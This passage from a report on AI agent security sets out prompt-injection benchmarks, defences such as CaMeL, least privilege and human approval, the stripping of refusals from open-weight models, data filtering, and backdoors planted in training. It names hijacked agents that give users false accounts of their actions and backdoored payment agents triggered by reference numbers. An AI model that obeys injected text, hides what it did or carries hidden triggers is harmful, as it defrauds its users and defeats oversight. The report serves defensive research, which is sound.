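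These figures suggest that leading models have become much harder to hijack with known kinds of attack, but they can do far worse against an attacker that learns. Gray Swan also trains an automated attacker, Shade, to find injections that work. Anthropic reports results from a test in which Gray Swan compared Shade with a stronger version trained on more varied attacks. Gray Swan ran both versions on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the target models could reason before answering.

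| Model | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with a filter on incoming text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios it used to measure the results. Criminals rarely get to practise on an exact copy of their target. But the jump for Opus 5, from under 3% to over 90%, resembles CAISI's result from early 2025, even though Opus 5 is far more capable than the model CAISI tested. Opus 5 also went from being more resistant than both Fable models against the earlier attacker to being less resistant than both against the stronger one.

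The success rate of attacks also depends heavily on the kind of agent. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. A developer could publish either result as the model's resistance to prompt injection.

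Tests from outside the leading companies also gave mixed results. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering many models, attacks compromised the agent in 19.6% of runs, and newer or more capable models were not reliably safer. GPT-5 was compromised in 26.3% of runs and the much smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) reports that attacks fully succeeded in 5.6% of 14,560 runs against an agent framework from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The study's two judging methods nearly agreed on full success but put partial compliance at 2.0% and 7.3%, so any such rate depends partly on what the judge counts as obeying the attacker.

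Comparisons between companies need particular care, because an attacker trained against one company's models may do worse against another's for that reason alone. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which also used Shade, warns that Gray Swan had trained the attacker against Claude models.

### Training models to rank instructions by source

Developers can train a model to give more weight to some sources of instructions than to others. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed ranking the developer's instructions first, the user's second, and text from tools last. Training examples contain conflicts between these levels, and the model learns to follow the higher one. Under this ranking, the payment agent would use an invoice to find out how much the firm owes but wouldn't follow instructions in it.

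The payment agent still has to recognise where each passage came from, which attackers try to disguise. A simpler measure, spotlighting, requires no further training. It marks untrusted text more conspicuously and tells the model to treat it as data. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), spotlighting barely helped. Attack success fell from 23.2% to 22.1% on DeepSeek V3.1 and from 11.1% to 8.1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it didn't fall on Kimi K2.5.

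Training has more effect. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes how OpenAI rewarded an attacking model, GPT-Red, for finding prompts that made other models violate their higher-priority instructions, then used those prompts to train GPT-5.6. A technique that imitates a model's own reasoning succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that developers can train away a technique once they know about it, but much weaker evidence that the training protects against techniques GPT-Red didn't find.

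The Arena results also suggest that training matters more than general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had nearly the same score on a hard science test, but their attack success rates were 8.5% and 4.8%. Across all the models, the correlation between ability and vulnerability was weak (−0.31) and, with so few models, could easily be due to chance. But training a model specifically against injection doesn't guarantee that it will resist attacks. Meta's SecAlign 70B, which was trained with one such method, was also in the competition. The later benchmark, which took up to nine successful attacks for each model and scenario, included 217 against SecAlign 70B and 44 against Claude Opus 4.5.

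The Decoder reports OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and Schneier writes that preventing it is impossible in the general case. A reader of Schneier's blog objected that other architectures might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The objection is reasonable, since the argument by David C at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also depends on how current models work, but it is little help to a firm that has to choose among the models now on sale.

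### Filters and monitors

Filters are separate programs that check a model's inputs or proposed actions for signs of danger. Anthropic uses filters it calls probes to inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In some products, a second program examines each action the model proposes and blocks those that look dangerous. With both in place, instructions hidden in an invoice would work only if the probes missed them, the model followed them, and the second program allowed the resulting payment.

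In Anthropic's test of agents that use a web browser, attacks on Fable 5.1 without the two layers succeeded in 2.64% of attempts and in ten of 110 scenarios. With both layers, no attack succeeded. However, testers had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reused them on newer models, so the attacks were not adaptive.

The probes reduced the success rate of the stronger version of Shade against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%, but it still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. This reduction is very useful against an attacker who gets only one try, but gives little protection against one who can try 200 times unnoticed. Firms therefore have good reason to record blocked attempts and follow them up.

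Filters can also interfere with each other. Fable 5.1 has a classifier meant to stop users from getting help with cyberattacks, and when it detects a risky request it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came through the older model. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A safeguard against misuse by customers had therefore given hijackers a weaker model to attack. (The classifier doesn't choose requests at random, so Fable 5.1 might have failed on some of those it passed on.)

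Defences with reported attack success rates of zero have failed against attackers who adapted to them. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) found in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* that the studies they reviewed still did limited testing against adaptive attackers.

### Separating control from untrusted data

Training and filtering are both meant to stop a model from being fooled. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, describes CaMeL, a system designed to limit the consequences when a model is fooled anyway. CaMeL uses two models, only one of which processes untrusted text.

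Suppose a clerk asks a CaMeL version of the payment agent to pay an invoice. A privileged model reads the clerk's request, but not the invoice, and writes a short program to open the invoice, find the amount and account number, and make the payment. A quarantined model with no access to tools then reads the invoice and fills in the two values. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program line by line. Hidden text in the invoice can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model wrote every step without seeing that text.

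The hidden text could still make the quarantined model return the criminal's account number, so the interpreter attaches a label, called a capability, to every value. The label records where the value came from and who may receive it. Before each tool runs, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. The firm's policy might allow payments only to account numbers from its own register of suppliers. An account number labelled as coming from an invoice would then fail the check, whatever the invoice said.

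CaMeL guarantees that untrusted data can't change which steps the agent takes or flow into a tool in a way the policy forbids. The guarantee doesn't depend on either model resisting the attack, but it does require correct software and a sensible policy, which somebody has to write. If the firm forgets to restrict account numbers, CaMeL will let a payment go to the thief's account. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the quarantined model's reports are true, so a hostile document could still produce a misleading summary.

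This security makes the agent somewhat less useful. Debenedetti and colleagues found that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The loss is small on average, but it will fall mostly on tasks where the agent must read something before it can decide what to do. An instruction such as "do whatever the customer's email asks" gives the privileged model almost nothing to plan with. Paying invoices suits the design much better, because the steps are nearly the same every time.

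### Least privilege

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its task requires. The payment agent might be allowed to pay existing suppliers up to a fixed amount, but not to add a supplier or change an account number. The payment would then fail even if the model followed all of the criminal's instructions.

Truong-Le and colleagues classify least privilege as containment because it limits the effects of an attack that has already succeeded. It therefore does not lower an attack success rate that counts how often the agent obeys the attacker, so standard tests can make it look worthless. CAISI's separate results for each task are more informative here. Its five attack tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing and deleting a user's largest files and demanding a ransom. An average success rate hides these differences in severity,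 which matter because least privilege is meant to rule out the most severe outcomes.

There is little evidence about how well such limits work in practice. In the literature that Truong-Le and colleagues reviewed, researchers had directly tested only 278 of the 660 pairings between an attack and a safeguard. The case for least privilege is strong but rests mostly on logic, since an agent can't misuse a permission it doesn't have. The difficulty is commercial, because people buy agents to save work and each permission they withhold leaves some of that work undone.

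### Human approval

A firm can also require a person to approve risky actions, but this works only if the agent can't get around the requirement. In the experiments in *I-HITL* (2026), agents received injected instructions to remove a spending cap, leak login credentials or take over an account. The attacks on spending caps and credentials each succeeded at least once against seven of the ten models tested, and account takeover succeeded against five. None succeeded against the Claude models. Even so, *I-HITL* calls better models an unsound foundation for security, because new attacks keep appearing.

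The person also needs accurate information. Successful attacks in the Arena usually left the user with an ordinary-looking reply, and sometimes with a false explanation of what the agent had done. A clerk who approves payments from the agent's summary could approve a theft. The approval screen should therefore take the account number and amount directly from the pending payment, and show whether the firm has paid that account before. Most products keep full records of the agent's actions, but Dziemian and colleagues doubt that people can check such long and complicated logs effectively.

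Approving requests is also tiring, and a clerk who sees 200 legitimate ones a day will soon stop reading them closely. Firms should therefore require approval only for large payments, new recipients and anything they can't reverse. Combined with least privilege, this leaves the agent free to handle routine bills. It also slows down an attacker who relies on repeated attempts, because the clerk may notice any attempt that needs approval.

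### What a low success rate can show

A failed hijacking attempt is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because a single success proves that the attack is possible under the test's conditions. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, comments on a case in which 6,000 attempts failed. He accepts that training has made injection much harder, but still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

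Future attackers will look for whatever the testers missed, and those 6,000 failed attempts can't be used to calculate how hard that is to find. The result would be impressive if the attempts were a random sample of the attacks an agent would face, because a true success rate above 0.05% would produce 6,000 straight failures less than 5% of the time.

Tests are better for comparisons, such as which of two models resists the same attacks more often, or how much a filter reduces the success rate of attacks on a firm's own system. Recorded hijackings are better evidence of how often criminals will attack the firm and how much money it will lose, which tests can't show. A careful firm would give more weight to tests in which adaptive attackers target its own agent, with its own tools and permissions, than to a developer's score on a public benchmark.

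### The attacker with a private model

None of these defences restrains a criminal who runs their own model. The firm and its provider install filters, permissions and approval screens around the firm's agent, but a criminal can leave them out of a private one. CaMeL would keep untrusted documents from redirecting the criminal's agent, but it would not block the criminal's own harmful requests, because CaMeL treats the user's requests as trusted.

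Training a model to rank instructions by source could even help a criminal who runs the model. The criminal would write its highest-ranking instructions, so a model that is good at ignoring instructions from anyone else would carry out the criminal's plan more reliably, and defenders would find it harder to distract with hidden text of their own. The model might still refuse harmful requests, but that depends on its refusal training, which the criminal can try to remove.

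## Experiments on removing safeguards from open-weight models and making them last

An attacker who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals, which lets them use abilities the model already has, or train it in a harmful skill it lacks. Removing refusals may take only a few dozen examples, while adding a skill takes expert data, practice exercises with a way of scoring the model's attempts, and a lot of computing power. How much the attacker gains from either depends on what the model learned before its release.

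### How a model loses its refusals

Refusal training makes a model tend to decline certain requests, such as explaining how a weapon works, but usually leaves in place what the model learned about the subject in pre-training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes earlier research that described the effect of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" on top of a model's abilities, which creates the illusion that the abilities themselves have changed.

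More fine-tuning can remove the wrapper. Training a model on examples of compliance with harmful requests shifts many of its weights slightly, until it is more likely to comply than decline. Refusal ablation gets a similar result without training. When a model is about to refuse, its internal state tends to move in a characteristic direction, much like the one West and Aydin described for answers favouring a politician. Anyone who holds the weights can edit them to prevent this movement, and the model then answers a harmful request much as it would any other.

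Hobbyists call refusal ablation "abliteration". In *Guardrails Under Test*, an article in the CTC Sentinel, the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, Hadley (2026) warns that stripped models can perform measurably worse than the originals. The outcome is less certain for the largest models, but researchers have demonstrated targeted removal on Kimi K2, a trillion-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

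People can also remove refusals unintentionally. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point to evidence in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can erode a model's safety training. A firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model for a legitimate business may therefore make it less safe, and may not notice unless it repeats the safety tests.

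### The safety gap

A developer that tests only the released version of a model learns how often it refuses, but very little about what it could do if it didn't refuse. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) published software for measuring the safety gap, which is the difference in effective dangerous capability between the released model and the same model without its safeguards. They define effective dangerous capability as a model's ability to give accurate, usable answers to harmful requests.

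A direct measurement would need a set of realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, which would itself be dangerous to publish. Dombrowski and colleagues instead multiply two safer measurements:

*E* = *a* × *r*,

where *a* is the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test about hazardous subjects and *r* is the share of openly dangerous requests with which it complies. They measured compliance with 1,111 questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and released no answers to them. They tested Meta's Llama 3 models, which have from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, which have from half a billion to 72 billion. One way they removed safeguards was to fine-tune the models on just 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers.

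The gap widened as the models got larger. This doesn't have to mean that larger models have weaker refusals. Suppose that a small model and a large one both comply with 10% of dangerous requests as released, and with 90% after losing their safeguards. If the small model answers 35% of the test questions correctly and the large one 75%, the gap is 0.28 for the small model and 0.60 for the large one. The refusals are equally good and equally fragile in both, but the large model has more knowledge behind them. (These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.)

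The direction of this finding is more trustworthy than its size. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer on the biology test that Dombrowski and colleagues used scores 46%, compared with an expected 25% for guessing at random among four options. Some of the measured capability may therefore be skill at taking tests, and larger models may have more of that skill too. Multiplying the two scores also assumes that the questions a model answers are no harder or easier for it than those it refuses. But whatever the exact scores, a developer that makes a model more knowledgeable without making its refusals harder to remove gives more usable knowledge to whoever removes them.

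### Tests of help for terrorists

Hadley runs Tech Against Terrorism, which tested whether 27 models would help with terrorism. In its pilot, the organisation graded nearly 2,500 responses to requests covering 26 of the 152 types of misuse it had identified. Twenty-three of the models were open-weight, including two versions that other people had stripped of safeguards and published. Each model received each request once, with no follow-up questions or jailbreaks.

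The models stripped of safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across the whole sample, the models fully refused in 57% of responses, and in another 15% they warned that the request was dangerous but answered it anyway. The models complied 17% of the time when testers admitted a harmful purpose, and 42% of the time when testers claimed to be researchers asking for the same technical content.

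So a terrorist can get a lot of help from ordinary models by lying. Removing the refusals roughly doubles the compliance rate again, and the user doesn't have to reword requests or risk having a provider close the account. The advantage is probably smaller for a persistent user, who could retry a refused request any number of times. It may also differ between models, so the fairest comparison is between each model with its refusals removed and the standard version of the same model. The pilot included both.

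Compliance is harmful only if the answers are useful, so Tech Against Terrorism had software run the equivalent web searches and graded how much each model added to what a competent person could have found. It judged that around a third of all responses gave real assistance beyond an ordinary search. On weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that exceeded public sources, and nine gave at least one that was accurate enough to act on. These model counts show that the failure is widespread, but not how often it happens.

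Hadley calls every figure in the pilot a lower bound. This is true of compliance, since real users can try again, but less clear for usefulness, because a grader can overrate an answer as easily as underrate it and nobody tried to carry out any of the plans. Compliance also varied by topic. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two thirds of those about operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations, topics that Hadley considers closer to what terrorist groups spend their time on.

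The CTC Sentinel article asks developers to try to remove the safeguards from their own models before releasing them, and to publish the results. OpenAI had done something very close to this a year earlier, though Hadley knew of no major open-weight release for which a developer had done so.

### OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the experiment. The researchers played an attacker who had plenty of money, technical expertise and access to specialist data, but lacked the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They used the same reinforcement learning tools that OpenAI uses to train its own models.

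The researchers first removed the model's refusals by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell almost to zero, while its scores on general tests held up. They then tried to make it more skilled in biology and cybersecurity.

For biology, the team trained the model to use a web browser while answering questions drawn from published and internal datasets, some built with experts. The team also trained it to find mistakes in laboratory protocols, where it had trailed human experts most in early tests. The modified model improved substantially on many tests. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released version scored about zero because it always refused, while the modified version beat the experts' score of about 20%. The modified version was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols, despite the extra training.

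Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and the use of the browser. Even though the experiment was designed to add skill, much of the gain came from releasing knowledge the model already had and letting it look up the rest. The expense of adding skill therefore protects the public less than one might hope, because removing refusals is cheap and a browser is easy to get.

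For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which are exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden piece of text. This raised its score on the hardest challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. On simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to string many steps together, it scored zero without hints, as did every other model in the comparison.

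Wallace and colleagues give two reasons why the training achieved so little. First, the original model had never refused the cybersecurity tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Second, most of its failures had little to do with security. It managed its time badly, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon, and earlier training had already covered such general skills extensively. The team tried several other methods, including training on a stronger model's successful attempts, but none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each of the hardest challenges to solve three quarters of them. An attacker studying a private copy of some software could make that many attempts, but one attacking a live system would probably attract attention.

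### The case for releasing gpt-oss

OpenAI compared the modified model with two kinds of alternative, one of which was its own hosted model, o3. It used o3 to gauge absolute danger, having judged that model to be below the "High" level in its safety framework. In biology, "High" means giving meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known biological threat. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On four tests by SecureBio, an independent non-profit organisation, the two were about equal on average. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded the modified model had not reached "High" capability in either field.

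To estimate marginal risk, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with open-weight models that were already available, including DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. On most of the biology tests, at least one of these models matched or nearly matched gpt-oss as it was before malicious fine-tuning. The fine-tuned version generally scored highest, though often by little, and it beat R1 equipped with a browser by three to five points on SecureBio's tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk but wouldn't substantially advance what open-weight models could do.

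The comparison was fairly conservative in one respect, because the team hadn't maliciously fine-tuned the rival models. Those models would presumably have improved too, so the modified gpt-oss probably looked further ahead of them than it was. OpenAI's researchers also had better tools than nearly any criminal would. The weaker step is inferring from OpenAI's failure to make the model more dangerous that nobody else could. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, that other people have built more elaborate tools around models, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI was also testing a model it wanted to release, which doesn't make the results wrong but is a good reason for somebody else to repeat the experiment.

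### Whether the reasoning still holds in 2026

Open-weight models may now be able to carry out a cyberattack from beginning to end. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests of a newer Moonshot model shortly before its planned open-weight release in July. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

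OpenAI used different simulated networks, so the comparison with gpt-oss's score of zero is only rough. The newer simulation also had no defenders watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The result is still worrying because the institutes hadn't modified Kimi K3 at all, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to attack the network or to write code that exploits software flaws. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, refusals by other recent open-weight models were just as small an obstacle. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, and the testers got past this by asking again a few times. An attacker who wants help with hacking may therefore not need to remove a model's refusals or improve its hacking skills.

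The marginal-risk argument depends on which models a developer chooses for comparison.

| Model | Average progress through the 32-step attack | Result on a test of exploiting software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June 2026 | Step 11 | Score of 24% |
| Kimi K3 | Step 17 | Score of 32%, with full control of the target in none of 41 tasks |
| Most capable US hosted models | Step 28.5 | Full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks on average |

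Kimi K3 looks fairly harmless compared with the US models, but considerably more advanced than GLM-5.2. The comparison with GLM-5.2 is more informative about release, because UK AISI and CAISI tested the US models with safeguards switched off, and an ordinary attacker would face those safeguards. A hosted model adds to an attacker's options only what the attacker can get it to do with its safeguards on.

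Small increases can also add up, as Bengio and colleagues cautioned. If every new model is 10% more capable than the one before it, seven releases nearly double the capability an attacker can download. Wallace and colleagues therefore advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers periodically check whether the accumulated gains have changed the appropriate threshold for release.

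The method OpenAI used in 2025 is still good, but its conclusion applied to one model at one time. A developer would have to repeat the malicious fine-tuning with its own model and the current alternatives. The cybersecurity results also can't replace results in biology, where knowledge and laboratory skill matter more than persistence.

Some developers have become more cautious. Tse and colleagues, from the safety organisation Concordia AI and from Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, describe how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested it first, wider access followed, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a statement by another developer, Thinking Machines, also favours staged release. Staging gives defenders time to prepare and the developer a last chance to decide against publishing the weights.

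### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

The most promising way to make a safeguard last is to prevent the model from learning the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The models had the same design and were trained on the same amount of text, about 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They differed in whether the researchers had filtered out biology documents that could help somebody make a weapon.

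The full filter had two stages. Software first searched each document for terms common in hazardous biology, and more than 90% of documents passed without further inspection. A small language model then screened the rest for documents to discard, so a harmless article on cell biology could still be kept. A stricter version skipped the second stage and discarded every document the search had flagged, between 8% and 9% of the main training text. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model.

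The researchers tested the models on a published set of questions about knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. They first removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In one format, where the model couldn't see all the possible answers together, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop.

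The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text that the filter had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted this through 10,000 steps (small updates to the weights) on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles also quickly undid the best of the added safeguards, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

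Filtering doesn't stop a model from using a dangerous fact after reading it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant summary with each question. An attacker could therefore connect a filtered model to a search engine or a private library. The researchers point out that a person could use the same search engine without the model. That is a fair reply for simple facts, but less so for a task that requires combining many papers, which is the sort of work people use capable models for.

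Combining filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that hazardous subjects scramble its internal state, partly fixed this weakness. Models with both protections resisted answering even when they were given the answer. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents. The team also tried teaching models false biology, hoping that errors would be harder to correct than gaps in knowledge, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. The false documents sometimes raised the filtered models' test scores.

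These were small models that could answer questions but couldn't hold a conversation or act as agents, so it matters whether filtering also works at larger scale. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes encouraging work by Rathi and Radford, who found that filtering reduced knowledge of the unwanted subject more in larger models. If that trend continued, filtering would have the most effect in the largest models, where the safety gap is widest. However, their largest model had 1.8 billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion in Kimi K3.

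The same article covers models of proteins and genomes, whose developers have relied heavily on filtering training data. Evo 2, a model of DNA, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Other researchers later fine-tuned it on those genomes and improved some abilities that could help with both medicine and weapons. Nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have performed, so it isn't clear how much of the protection the fine-tuning removed.

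In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model on filtered text and also regularly interrupted the training to push the model's weights away from predicting text on the unwanted subject. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject. For a model with a billion weights, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model's predictions as with filtering alone. This is a large gain from a simple change, but the test measured text prediction, which is some way from the ability to practise or misuse medicine.

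### Why filtering works better for knowledge than for refusal

The evidence suggests that the same method, training only on decent text, does not make a model permanently polite. O'Brien and colleagues tested some models that other researchers had trained on data with toxic and harmful writing filtered out. These models were not consistently better at resisting malicious fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. Some earlier experiments even found that filtered models were easier to jailbreak, which fits the finding in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that some exposure to toxic text made a model easier to detoxify.

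O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in how much precise information a behaviour requires. Knowing how to grow a particular virus requires many exact facts, which appear in a small fraction of documents. If a developer removes those documents, the model can't reconstruct the facts from novels and news reports, so an attacker has to find the facts and teach them to the model. But a model that can comply with harmless requests needs hardly any more information to comply with harmful ones, so an attacker only has to shift an existing tendency, and a few dozen examples may be enough.

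This is still a hypothesis, but it explains the main results well. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews a wider set of experiments and reaches a similar judgement. Filtering seems to produce lasting safeguards when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets narrow scientific topics or simple tendencies such as toxicity. It may fail on narrow topics because models work out the missing details from the surrounding material, since language models are surprisingly good at inferring general knowledge from scattered evidence.

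Cybersecurity is a difficult case for the same reason. Developers can filter most virology out of the training data and still sell a useful programming assistant, but knowing how to break into software overlaps heavily with knowing how to secure it. Whether filtering can separate the two is an open question, according to Casper and colleagues. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also describes filtering as hard to get right for such dual-use information, but argues for it over the available alternatives because safeguards added later are so weak. For hosted models, it suggests offering a filtered version to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. An open-weight developer can't restrict access this way once it has published the capable version.

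### Why filtering did little in gpt-oss

OpenAI filtered some of the training data for gpt-oss, but this appeared to achieve little. The company reused a filter for hazardous material from an earlier model and roughly halved the weight of several biology datasets in the training mix. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced. After they removed both models' refusals, o4-mini had no clear advantage in biology.

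This conflicts less with the results of O'Brien and colleagues than it may seem to. Halving the biology text still leaves half of it, and a large model may learn a fact that appears only a few times. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all the relevant documents, and accepted the loss of many harmless ones to do so. The comparison with o4-mini mainly tested the halving, and the two models may have differed in other ways that affected their scores. Casper and colleagues conclude that the results of filtering probably depend on how developers do it, and complain that developers publish too little detail for anyone to compare methods precisely.

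Because twice as much biology text made so little difference to o4-mini, Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might not gain much by giving gpt-oss more of it. That seems reasonable for ordinary biology, but the hazardous documents that OpenAI filtered out might matter far more than an equal amount of general text.

### Tamper-resistant training and unlearning

Developers who have already trained a model on unfiltered data can still try to protect it afterwards. In tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly simulates malicious fine-tuning, or disturbs the model's internal state to imitate it, and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack makes less progress. Unlearning aims to erase a subject from a finished model, for example by training it to produce useless internal states whenever the subject comes up. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper described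 progress in this research as very limited. In later tests, researchers have usually undone such safeguards with a modest amount of fine-tuning.

The likely reason is that both methods tend to hide knowledge without removing it. Pre-training spreads what a model knows across billions of weights, and a short period of later training changes how the model retrieves that knowledge more than the knowledge itself. An attacker then only has to find another way to retrieve it. Filtering avoids this problem because the model never learns the knowledge.

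These safeguards are also hard to test, because whoever invents a defence must also attack it, and an attack can fail simply because it was badly tuned. Dombrowski and colleagues built automatic tuning into their toolkit because small changes in an attack's settings can determine whether it succeeds against a supposedly resistant model. Tse and colleagues warn that reviewers can overestimate how durable a safeguard is, and recommend that developers treat their estimates of the remaining risk as more uncertain for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

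Other proposals would withhold part of the model from attackers. A developer could train a model so that certain abilities are confined to a separate module, then release the model without that module. Researchers have demonstrated this only at small scale. A developer could also publish most of a model's layers and run the rest on its own computers, or encrypt the weights so that nobody can modify the model without permission. Each of these gives the developer some of the control that a hosted provider has, but reduces the independence that leads people to choose open-weight models.

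### What tampering costs an attacker

The experiments put very different prices on the changes an attacker might want to make.

| Change | Resources | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals from an open-weight model with 70 billion weights | One graphics card and less than $200 | Refusals fell to about 1% |
| Adding biology skill to gpt-oss | Expert data, OpenAI's training tools and an assumed computing budget of at least $1 million | Large gains, mostly from lost refusals and web browsing |
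| Adding cybersecurity skill to gpt-oss | The same tools and assumed budget, with 264 practice challenges | No clear gain |
| Restoring filtered biology knowledge to a model with 6.9 billion weights | About 17 hours on two advanced chips, and a research collection of 24,453 documents | Substantial resistance to the end of the test |

Hadley takes the $200 figure from older research on a now-obsolete model, but nothing suggests that removing refusals has become much more expensive. The 17 hours of computing in the filtering experiment were not expensive either. O'Brien and colleagues admit that an attacker who can manage 100 steps of fine-tuning can manage thousands, and they think that good data may be the real obstacle. The data collection used in the research was part of a project that cost over $200,000, and it covers only harmless stand-ins for the most dangerous material. An attacker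 would have to collect the dangerous material itself, which takes expertise and could attract attention. Nobody has tested how much of this data an attacker would need.

These prices apply only to the first person who makes the change, because others can download the result. A safeguard that costs $1 million to remove would stop ordinary criminals only until someone with $1 million removed it and shared the model. Such a safeguard is still worth having if few such people exist and most of them prefer to keep their work private, but a developer can't count on either condition.

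Kimi K3 is far too large for a home computer, so anyone using a copy without safeguards would need to rent machines or find a service willing to host it. Hadley calls this a logistics barrier and expects it to fall once someone with the means offers such a service, perhaps from a country with permissive laws. Other large models already cost little to run. UK AISI estimated that a full attempt at its simulated network attack would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

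These studies all tested models rather than people, so they don't show how much more harm a novice could do with a stripped model than without one. A model that passes a test on laboratory protocols doesn't give its user practical lab skills or the right materials. The studies also concentrate on weapons and hacking, where the harm could be greatest, but a criminal who wants to rob a firm by impersonating its supplier needs neither rare knowledge nor a million dollars of training. Any model that can write a business letter can write a fraudulent one, and no developer could filter out the ability to write letters without making the model useless for ordinary work.

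## Experiments on planting hidden behaviour before release

A payment agent can steal from the firm that uses it even if nobody has hijacked it and its developer is honest. Suppose somebody tampered with the model's training so that it pays a criminal whenever an invoice has a certain style of reference number. The developer tests the model, finds nothing wrong and releases it, and the firm buys it with no reason for suspicion. The criminal can then trigger payments without having the model's weights or putting instructions in the invoice.

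### Sabotage and subversion

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides secret tampering with a model into sabotage, which makes the model worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A state might sabotage a rival's model to slow down weapons research. A criminal who wants to steal through a payment agent needs subversion, because making the agent worse wouldn't make it send the criminal money.

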